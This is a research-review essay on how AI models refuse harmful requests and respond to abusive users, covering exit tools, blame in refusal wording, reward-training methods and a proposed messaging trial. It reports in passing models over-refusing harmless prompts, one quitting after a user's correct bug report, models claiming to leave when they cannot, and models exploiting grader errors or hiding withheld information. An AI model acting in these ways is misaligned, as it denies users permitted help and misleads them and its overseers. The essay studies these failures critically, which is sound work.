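GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 show that a model can object to insults and keep working. Judging from the totals, at least 26 of GPT-5.5's final replies and at least 32 of Grok's did both. They resemble the most successful replies in the larger Alexa test, which gave the user something to move on to. However, a reply needed only substantive content to be labelled as task work, and nobody checked whether that content was correct. If three scripts have already crashed, giving the user a fourth faulty one may be worse than pausing.

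Across 384 conversations, the models produced no hard disengagements in the first three turns, four on the fourth turn and 62 on the fifth. Language made little difference overall, with 30 of those on the last turn in English and 32 in Chinese. In a smaller set of conversations, the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the assistant personally, and only 1 of 64 ended in a hard disengagement, compared with 11 of 96 when the user escalated to abuse on the same tasks. The scripts also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that models distinguish anger about the work from abuse.

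Guey and colleagues also had people label many of the replies, and compared those labels with the machine's using F1, a score that is 1 when the two sets match exactly. F1 was 0.84 for hard disengagement but only 0.64 to 0.68 for soft withdrawal. The soft withdrawal label is loose, since at least ten of Grok's final replies counted both as soft withdrawal and as working on the task.

Guey and colleagues didn't code moral condemnation, so their study can't show which models are punitive. "I don't respond to insults" and "You should be ashamed of how you talk to me" would both count as boundaries. Fable 5's 47 boundaries could therefore be polite, scathing or a mixture.

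None of these replies closed the conversation. In the four conversations where a model said on the fourth turn that it wouldn't continue, the script sent the next insult anyway, and only one of them ended with the model saying so again. If a model writes "I will leave the conversation here" but has no way to leave, it has told the user something false, and the user will find this out by sending another message.

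### Models that can leave

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to signal that they wanted to leave a conversation. They could call a software tool, write a code word, or say so when asked after each reply. When three open-weight models continued conversations from real chat logs, they chose to leave between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model, the method and the set of logs.

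Ensign and colleagues think the true rates are lower. About 22% of one model's exits through the inserted question were mistakes. For instance, a model that had been translating text for a user might treat the question as more text to translate. Models also left up to four times as often when they took over a conversation that another model had begun. Adjusting for both problems lowers the range to 0.06% to 7%, so the highest rate is still more than a hundred times the lowest.

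The exit method affected both how many conversations a model left and which ones. This may be partly because the inserted question asked whether the model had felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable", while with the tool and the code word the model was simply told it could switch to a new conversation. A company that gave its model an exit could therefore change how often chats end by describing the exit differently.

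Models left conversations because of harmful requests and abuse, but also because of disgusting subjects and users who told them they were wrong. One small Qwen model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. Its stated reason was that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. If it could actually end chats, that model might close one on a user who had only reported a bug. Ensign and colleagues turned the situations they found into a test set of 1,630 prompts, but each prompt is a single message, and the set includes no abusive users.

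Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool that actually ended the conversation, with instructions that paraphrased Anthropic's description of its own chat-ending feature. The model ended all 12 conversations in which the user asked it to, and 8 of 16 in which the user kept pressing for something harmful. It ended none of the 16 with verbal abuse and none of the 8 with a user in distress. It ended 2 of the 12 in which the user was rude but still focused on the task, the group the spreadsheet user most resembles.

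The samples are small enough that, even with no exits in 16 conversations, the true exit rate could be as high as one in five. But the result fits a finding Mehta quotes from Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In most cases, that model's stated preference was to try to help abusive users rather than leave.

Having the tool also made Sonnet 4.6 slightly more appeasing towards abusive users, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Mehta suggests that the model shows firmness by leaving instead of through its words. This explanation doesn't fit the abusive conversations, where the model never left. Another copy of Sonnet 4.6 did the rating, though a different Claude model checked a sample of its ratings.

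### Refusals of harmful requests

To study cases where the request itself is the problem, Li and colleagues sent 16 models the same 200 harmful prompts, which covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. Their coding scheme has three layers. The first records whether the model did what the user asked. If it didn't, the second records the main reason for the refusal, and the third records features of the wording, including "negative stance", which means calling the request or the intention behind it wrong.

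The models refused 77% of the time, and a safety filter blocked another 2% of replies before the model could write anything. Ethical reasons accounted for an average of 70%, but the share varied widely between models. The table gives a selection.

| Model | No reason | Ethical reason | Apology | Calls the request wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 8% | 94% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 73% | 40% | 55% |
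| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 87% | 4% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 89% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 92% | 1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 75% | 4% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 21% | 0% | 11% |

OpenAI's models changed most. GPT-4o usually apologised and gave no reason, while GPT-5.3 usually gives a reason and doesn't apologise. Anthropic's models were already judging requests in early 2024. Both companies' models apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in only between 0 and 4% by early 2026.

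Li and colleagues worry that nothing has replaced the apology as a way of protecting the user's face. The apology may not have protected it much, since nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's bare refusals were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", and few people find a stock reply comforting. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) found that chatbot users in 2023 were more likely to turn hostile just after an apology, though difficult conversations may produce more apologies and more hostility.

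The newer models do more to help the user continue after a refusal. GPT-5.3 offered to help with something else in 85% of its refusals, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom made such offers but supplied safer material in 67% of its refusals. Users in Zheng's experiment preferred both a reason and a redirection to a bare refusal, so on that evidence the change since GPT-4o is probably an improvement.

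### Does an ethical reason blame the user?

Li and colleagues argue that a refusal places responsibility with the model when it cites inability, with the company when it cites policy, and with the user when it cites ethics. They conclude that most refusals blame the user, and they suggest that recent training may be making models morally condescending.

Li and colleagues are too quick to treat an objection to a request as a judgement of the person making it. Their category of ethical reasons covers any mention of harm, illegality or impropriety. One of the sample refusals in their codebook reads "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone", which identifies who might be hurt without commenting on the user's character. In another example, GPT-5.3 tells a user who asked about a suicide method that it can't provide instructions for self-harm, and points them towards help.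 Li and colleagues code the reason as ethical, but even under their own scheme the reply has no negative stance.

In the table, GPT-5.3 gave an ethical reason in 87% of its refusals and called the request wrong in 61%. So at least a quarter of its refusals gave an ethical reason without calling the request wrong.

Negative stance is a better measure of blame, but by definition it concerns the act or the intention. "Creating and distributing malware is unethical and illegal" counts, although it condemns malware and only implies blame of the reader. "You are a criminal" would presumably count as well. Braithwaite's theory predicts opposite effects for these two sentences, but the scheme cannot distinguish them.

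The argument still has some merit. Refusing a request because it is wrong implies that the user wanted something wrong, and one of Tang's interviewees felt shame at much less. Li and colleagues studied only the models' text, so we can't tell from their results whether most users notice the implication. High rates of negative stance also seem to conflict somewhat with OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance against lecturing, though a sentence calling malware illegal hardly counts as lecturing.

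The most important finding is that about 40% of the models' refusals on self-harm took a negative stance, even though the models were more sympathetic on this topic than on any other. People who ask about self-harm often already feel ashamed, and the British clinical guidance that Li and colleagues cite calls for a non-judgmental attitude.

Some of that 40% is probably milder than it sounds. GPT-5.5 did the labelling after learning the codes from 25 worked examples. One example counts it as a negative stance when a model calls self-harm "a destructive behavior" that can cause injury and distress. Another does the same when a model says it would not be "safe or ethical" to help someone take harmful substances, although the model is calling its own help unethical. A doctor might say either thing without meaning to judge. The rate also comes from only 15 prompts, so a few unusual ones could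 shift it a lot. These caveats don't make the judgment useful, since a reply can decline to describe a method and offer support without calling anything wrong.

A sympathetic refusal can also judge the user. When a user asked where to stab someone to do the most damage, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and urged anyone with thoughts of harming others to see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues label this advice as solidarity but point out that it treats the user as ill. Unlike the sentence about malware, it comments on the user. A novelist would find it absurd, but it may be the most useful line in the reply for someone who does have such thoughts.

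### How far to trust the codes

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two authors coded 100 replies by hand, 77 of them refusals, and their average kappa for features of wording was 0.95. GPT-5.5's labels matched the agreed human labels well on apologies (0.93) and fairly well on negative stance (0.79).

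It did worse on three other codes:

- Explanatory preface, where the model leads up to the refusal with an explanation, scored 0.55.
- Normative suggestion, where the model recommends something else as the better thing to do, scored 0.59.
- Executed alternative, where the model supplies safer content, scored 0.61.

A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did worse. Its kappa with the human labels on normative suggestion was 0.24, because it found only 6 of the 20 cases that people had marked. It also missed both of the explanatory prefaces that people had marked. Differences between models on these two codes are therefore weak evidence. This matters for normative suggestion because users may find sentences like "you should talk to her honestly instead" preachy.

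The near-perfect agreement between the two human coders also calls for some caution, because they had refined the scheme together over several rounds. For *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), Parikh and two student assistants with about 45 minutes of training coded how models behave when users push them, and their agreement was only 0.46 on a similar scale. The comparison is indirect because the codes were different, but it suggests that newcomers would agree on Li's codes less often than the people who wrote them.

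### Why the two studies don't conflict

Gemini 2.5 Pro called the request wrong in 91% of its refusals in Li's study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never remarked on the user's abuse in Guey's. Google may have changed how its models respond between the two versions, but one model could easily do both, just as many people would object to a plan to rob a stranger but let an insult to themselves pass. The request in Li's study could hurt somebody, so a model that declines has an obvious reason to say so. In Guey's study, the request is harmless and the insults are aimed only at the assistant.

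The measures also differ. If a model refuses to write malware but offers to explain how to remove it, Li's codes count the response as a firm refusal, while Guey's don't count it as disengagement at all. In Mehta's test, Sonnet 4.6 left half of the conversations with persistent harmful requests and none of the abusive ones, so a company that wants to know how its assistant treats angry customers will learn little from a benchmark of dangerous prompts.

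Parikh adds a third situation, in which the user pressures the model to give in. Sixty models from 13 companies faced users who insisted that 5 × 9 is 54, begged for a false doctor's note or wanted praise for a reckless plan. The way models stood firm varied considerably by company. Anthropic's models were more likely than average to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative, while OpenAI's were less likely to warn or name feelings. Google's models cited their own rules or their nature as an AI in 37% of the first set of conversations, compared with 12% across all models. Li similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited policy more often than any other model.

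Google's models also apologised while keeping their position in 43% of that first set, but Li found apologies in only 4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals. Apologies may therefore have become rare in refusals of dangerous requests while persisting in milder disagreements.

Models from the same company can respond differently to abuse. The two Claude models in Guey's study behaved alike, but GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did not. GPT-5.5 never ended an exchange and worked on the task in 38 of its 48 final replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol ended 15 exchanges and worked on the task in 12 of its final replies. Companies would have to repeat such tests with each release.

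Both teams have published their data, so finding out how often current models are punitive would take fairly little work. Someone could mark each reply as judging the person, the act or neither. Guey's 2,240 replies are the better place to start because they include the boundaries that models set when a user insulted them, which nobody has yet sorted by tone.

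## Training the wording and measuring its effects

A company can change the wording of a suspension email by editing a template, but it has to influence the wording of a model's refusals through training, because the model writes each refusal anew.

After a model has learned to predict text, training usually continues in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores usually come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Written rules such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) can guide the people and models that write the examples and judge the responses.

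A model can pick up blaming language at any of these points without anyone intending it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, warn that raters without precise instructions fall back on their own views, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people elsewhere. In another, the trained model refused every harmless test prompt because the safety ratings contained too few cases where refusing a harmless request got a low score. Those ratings were only 1% of the reward model's data. Similarly, if most of the highly rated refusals in the data scold the user, a reward model may learn to favour scolding.

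### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried to control style more directly. They broke the desired behaviour down into 21 statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user's request or values. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. During reinforcement learning, the system adds these estimates to the reward model's score:

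total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is the weight of that statement. (A few extra terms combine the statements into overall grades such as "ideal".)

Suppose someone asks how to get into an ex-partner's email, and the model writes three candidate refusals:

- Plain: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."
- Helpful: "I'm sorry, I can't help you get into someone else's email. I can help you secure your own."
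- Scolding: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. You should be ashamed of asking."

The weights and scores below are invented. The weights are in brackets.

| Refusal | Reward model's score | Apologises (+1) | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−3) | Adds content (−2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Helpful | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Scolding | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

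The reward model alone would have put the plain refusal last. With the rules added, it comes first.

Mu and colleagues didn't choose their weights by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model generated four responses of known quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed ones (for example, a judgmental one) and a response with forbidden content. A fitting procedure then adjusted the weights to make each better response outscore each worse one by at least 1. The penalty for a pair is

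max(0, 1 + worse response's total − better response's total)

In the example, the plain refusal beats the helpful one by only 0.8, so that pair has a penalty of 0.2. The procedure would adjust the weights to widen the gap. The plain refusal already beats the scolding one by 3.2, so that pair has no penalty. People had to label only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

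The helpful refusal lost because OpenAI's 2024 rules for most forbidden requests called for only a short apology and a statement of inability. They penalized additional content and any mention of a policy. OpenAI was therefore training its models to leave out both blame and reasons, which made the ideal response the bare refusal that Wester's participants found most frustrating. Most of GPT-4o's refusals in Li's study had exactly this form. For self-harm, the rules instead required sympathy and gentle encouragement to seek help.

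The method can also favor helpful refusals over bare ones. Changing the weight on additional content from −2 to +1 would put the helpful refusal first, with a score of 6.2. But it would also raise the scolding refusal from 0.8 to 2.3, because the grader partly counts the scolding as additional content. A company that wanted reasons without blame would need separate statements for a reason, a safe alternative and a judgment of the user.

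Researchers on the team compared three models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-Based Rewards gave the best balance, but training on human ratings did better on style. Among smaller models, 94% of refusals were in the ideal style after training on human ratings, compared with 77% after Rule-Based Rewards and none after helpfulness data alone. The raters had detailed instructions and months of practice, so good instructions may matter more than whether a person or a model applies them. The style scores came from the same kind of grader that supplied the rewards, and they covered every feature of the ideal style, so they don't show how much blame the training removed.

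The largest grader was right about judgmental language 91% of the time. During training, a model can learn to exploit the remaining errors, for example by implying blame in ways the grader misses. The definition of judgmental language is also broad. Mu and colleagues use "judgy" for a refusal that many readers would find mild. It declines to explain how to make a bomb, then offers help with anything "that doesn't threaten people's safety and lives".

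### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI changed what it considers an ideal refusal in 2025 with safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5. The model now learns three options from example responses: answer fully, give general help without dangerous details, or decline courteously with a brief reason and alternatives. If the user states a clear intent to harm, the model should refuse courteously even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

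In reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however useful it is. A bare refusal might be perfectly safe but score 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a clear reason and a useful alternative might earn 0.6.

OpenAI tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. In a separate test on openly malicious prompts, an automated grader scored the safe-completion model's safe responses more than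 a point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the refusal-trained model's.

The formula does not penalise blame. A scolding refusal that offers the same alternatives as a neutral one gets a lower reward only if the helpfulness score happens to reflect tone. On OpenAI's four-point scale for testing helpfulness, a hard refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education or an explanation of the risk scores 2, so a lecture could score higher than a polite bare refusal. This may partly explain why GPT-5 called requests wrong far more often than GPT-4o in Li's study, though the two models differ in many other ways.

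OpenAI has since begun to mention tone in its test results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". This finding combines refusals with caveats, so it gives no separate figure for blame. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. These users are treated more severely, including any flagged by mistake, which gives OpenAI more reason to word those refusals neutrally.

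*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. The aim is to add an explanation and constructive alternatives to the model's refusals without changing the decision to refuse.

### How reward models score refusals

Zheng and colleagues had five specialised reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score the same kinds of reply that their participants had rated. The replies were to 45 innocent-looking requests and 440 that looked harmful, with no stated motive, a benign one or a malicious one.

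Unlike the participants, most of the reward models responded strongly to motive. For innocent-looking requests, a malicious motive shifted the highest scores from compliance to direct and explained refusals. For harmful-looking requests, the models' rankings differed, and two of the six ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Two companies that trained the same assistant with different reward models could therefore get very different refusals.

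Reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, although participants liked it best, and several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues consider this a mismatch that developers should correct, but rewarding these vague replies could train models to hide that they are withholding information. It would be better to teach reward models to score partial help highly when the reply admits that it is partial.

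These scores also don't show whether reward models favour blame, because explained and direct refusals differ in length and information as well as tone. But Pasch found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do, which gives some reason to worry.

*WildReward* (2026) builds reward models from what real users write after a response, sorting their reactions into five classes, the highest being clear satisfaction. A separate step checks whether the request justified a refusal. Without this check, an angry reply to a correct refusal could teach the reward model that refusing was wrong. Even with it, an angry reply doesn't show whether the user objected to the refusal or to its tone.

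### Pairs that differ only in blame

Training can target blame with pairs of responses that are identical in everything else. For the spreadsheet user, a pair might be:

- "Your last twelve messages contained insults, which came one after the other. I'm pausing here. Paste the error text and I'll carry on."
- "Your last twelve messages contained insults, which you should be ashamed of. I'm pausing here. Paste the error text and I'll carry on."

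Before any training, a company could run a thousand pairs of messages through its existing reward model, with one message in each pair blaming the user and the other neutral. Both messages would pause the task, give the same reason, offer the same help and have the same number of words. If the blaming version scored higher in 600 of the pairs, the company would know it had been rewarding blame.

Researchers already build similar pairs to correct other biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has GPT-4o rewrite the worse of two responses as little as possible to add one bias. A judge then sees the two responses in random order and checks which is better in substance and whether the bias is present. The method keeps a pair only if only the rewritten response shows the bias and the other response is better in substance. This is a sensible way to weaken a bias, but it doesn't isolate one, because a reward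 model can pick the right response on substance alone. For blame, the judge should instead confirm that the two responses are equal in substance.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs a response with a version of it that is better or worse on one attribute. It also includes pairs labelled as ties, which train the reward model to ignore features that shouldn't matter. A company could label two neutral refusals of different lengths as a tie, so that the reward model doesn't learn to treat brevity as politeness.

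After training on such pairs, the company should check that the model still refuses the same requests, because changing the framing in training can also change how readily it refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the wording of example refusals affects how often a model turns down harmless requests that look harmful. Replacing one stock refusal with 15 varied ones, some formal and some empathetic, reduced these mistaken refusals. Giving only the reason, with no refusal sentence, reduced them further.

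The company also has to decide which response in each pair is better. Preferring the neutral one is reasonable if the aim is to treat users respectfully, but if the aim is to reduce abuse, that choice is a guess until someone measures what users do next.

### What a model may learn instead

A model can most easily avoid blaming the user by not mentioning what the user did. For example, "I will leave the conversation here" would pass any test for judgmental language. To prevent such vagueness, the training data should include pairs in which a specific neutral message is preferred to a vague one. This can probably work, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that additional training pairs corrected reward models' bias towards vagueness more than they corrected most of the other biases tested.

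A model can also learn false apologies. If every refusal must include an apology, the model will apologise for decisions the company thinks are right, and may invent a fault ("I'm sorry, I misunderstood you"). It makes more sense to reward an apology only when something has gone wrong, for example after three scripts have failed.

Soft wording can invite further attempts. "I can't help with that right now" suggests that the user should ask again later. If each reworded request had an independent 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). Developers should count how often people retry after each wording and test whether the model keeps refusing over many turns. A refusal can be kind and still make clear that rewording the request won't change the answer.

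In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse supportively. They wrote 14 template responses based on methods such as psychological first aid and matched them to about 8,000 prompts on subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence. After training, the model nearly always refused and referred people to outside help, but its relevance score fell from 3.9 to 3.4 out of 5. It used the crisis template for factual questions and sometimes treated victims or witnesses as if they were planning the crime. A victim asking for advice could therefore be told to reflect on their choices, which implies blame even when the wording is gentle.

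The trained model also refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts in another benchmark, compared with 59% for the original. Barmina and colleagues think it had learned to refuse only within the subjects it was trained on. Giving the original model instructions for supportive refusals worked better on relevance and raised its overall score from 72 to 92 out of 100. These scores measure whether replies follow the chosen principles, and Barmina and colleagues caution that they aren't evidence that users were safer.

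### A trial of blame

To find out what blame does, a company could randomly assign different messages to users who receive the same restriction. Suppose it suspends accounts for 24 hours after repeated abuse. Every message starts "We have suspended your account for 24 hours", and the rest depends on the group:

| | No reason or appeal link | Reason and appeal link |
|---|---|---|
| No blame | Nothing more | "Your messages on 3 March contained repeated insults, which our rules don't allow. You can appeal here." |
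| Blame | "You should be ashamed of your behaviour." | Both of these additions |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of blame, and comparing the two columns would show the effect of giving a reason with an appeal link. The trial could also show whether blame does less damage when the user knows the reason. It couldn't separate the effect of the reason from that of the link, because that would take eight messages instead of four.

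Everyone must be able to appeal, whichever message they get, for example through the help page. Otherwise the restriction would be more severe for half the users. The company should also send all the messages from the same place, and add neutral sentences where needed so that messages that blame the user are as long as those that don't. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act would probably rule out the messages that give no reason, so the full trial would have to run elsewhere.

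The main outcome would be re-offence within, say, 30 days. Reviewers should judge the later conversations without knowing which message the user received. The company also needs to record who comes back, as these invented results for 1,000 users per group show:

| | Blame | No blame |
|---|---|---|
| Came back | 700 | 850 |
| Re-offended | 140 | 153 |
| Came back and did not re-offend | 560 | 697 |

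Among users who came back, 20% re-offended with blame and 18% without it, and blame also lost the company 137 well-behaved users. Blame still appears to work if the company counts only re-offences, because these fall from 15.3% to 14% of all users.

Some people who leave will take the same behaviour or request to another service. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), an interview study of 22 people about AI refusals in creative writing, counts a refusal as accepted when the person is willing to reflect on it instead of bypassing it, for example by switching to another AI system. A follow-up survey could ask suspended users whether they reflected on the suspension or bypassed it.

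A rise in appeals shouldn't count as a failure, because an appeal link produces more of them. The better measure is how many mistaken suspensions the appeals correct. To identify wrongly flagged users who never appeal, reviewers would have to check a random sample of suspensions. The company could then compare how many of these users left under each wording, and ask them whether the message made them feel ashamed or distressed.

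### How many users it would take

Suppose re-offence is 20% with one message and 17% with another. Three points is a reasonable target, since it is about the largest benefit of criticism that the larger Alexa test left plausible. The number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ (0.20 − 0.17)² ≈ 2,600

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The two products measure how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference.

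With 2,600 users for each of the four messages, or about 10,400 in all, the company could compare any two messages. Comparing everyone who was blamed with everyone who wasn't would be more precise, and could detect a difference of about 2 points. Finding out whether a reason changes the effect of blame by 3 points would take about 21,000 users. Detecting a drop from 20% to 19% would take nearly 25,000 users per group.

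A large AI company could manage this. Anthropic bans millions of accounts a year, though it couldn't use permanent bans to measure re-offence.

### Who should not be in the trial

Half of the 10,400 users would get a message that blames them. If only 15% of the flags were correct, as with the detector in the earlier example, the company would be shaming about 4,400 innocent people. It shouldn't do that to settle a question about wording, so it should have people review every flag before the trial assigns a message and include only clear cases.

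That safeguard makes it harder to measure the effect on innocent users. If review left 5% of the flags wrong, about 260 of the users blamed and 260 of the rest would be innocent. The trial could then detect a rise in the share of innocent users who leave from 20% to about 31%, but would probably miss a smaller one. Paid volunteers could provide some of the missing evidence if they agreed beforehand that some notices might be inaccurate and the researchers explained everything afterwards. However, their reactions would be milder than those of someone who had really lost access to their work.

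Before it assigns any messages, the company should also exclude children and anyone whose conversations suggest a crisis. It won't recognise all of them, so it needs staff who can respond to distress and a rule for stopping the trial early. Barmina and colleagues call for qualified psychologists, ethics review and protection for participants in any study of whether supportive refusals help people. A trial that deliberately shames some of its participants needs at least those safeguards. Its results wouldn't apply to the people it excluded, so a finding that blame deters hardened abusers wouldn't justify using it on someone in crisis.

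Asking users for specific consent would tell them that the company was testing messages that blame them, which could change how they react. An independent ethics board would have to decide whether the trial could go ahead without that consent. If the board refused, the company could still test the reason and the appeal link with neutral messages only. If the board agreed, the company should tell everyone about the trial when it ends and apologise to each person it had wrongly blamed.
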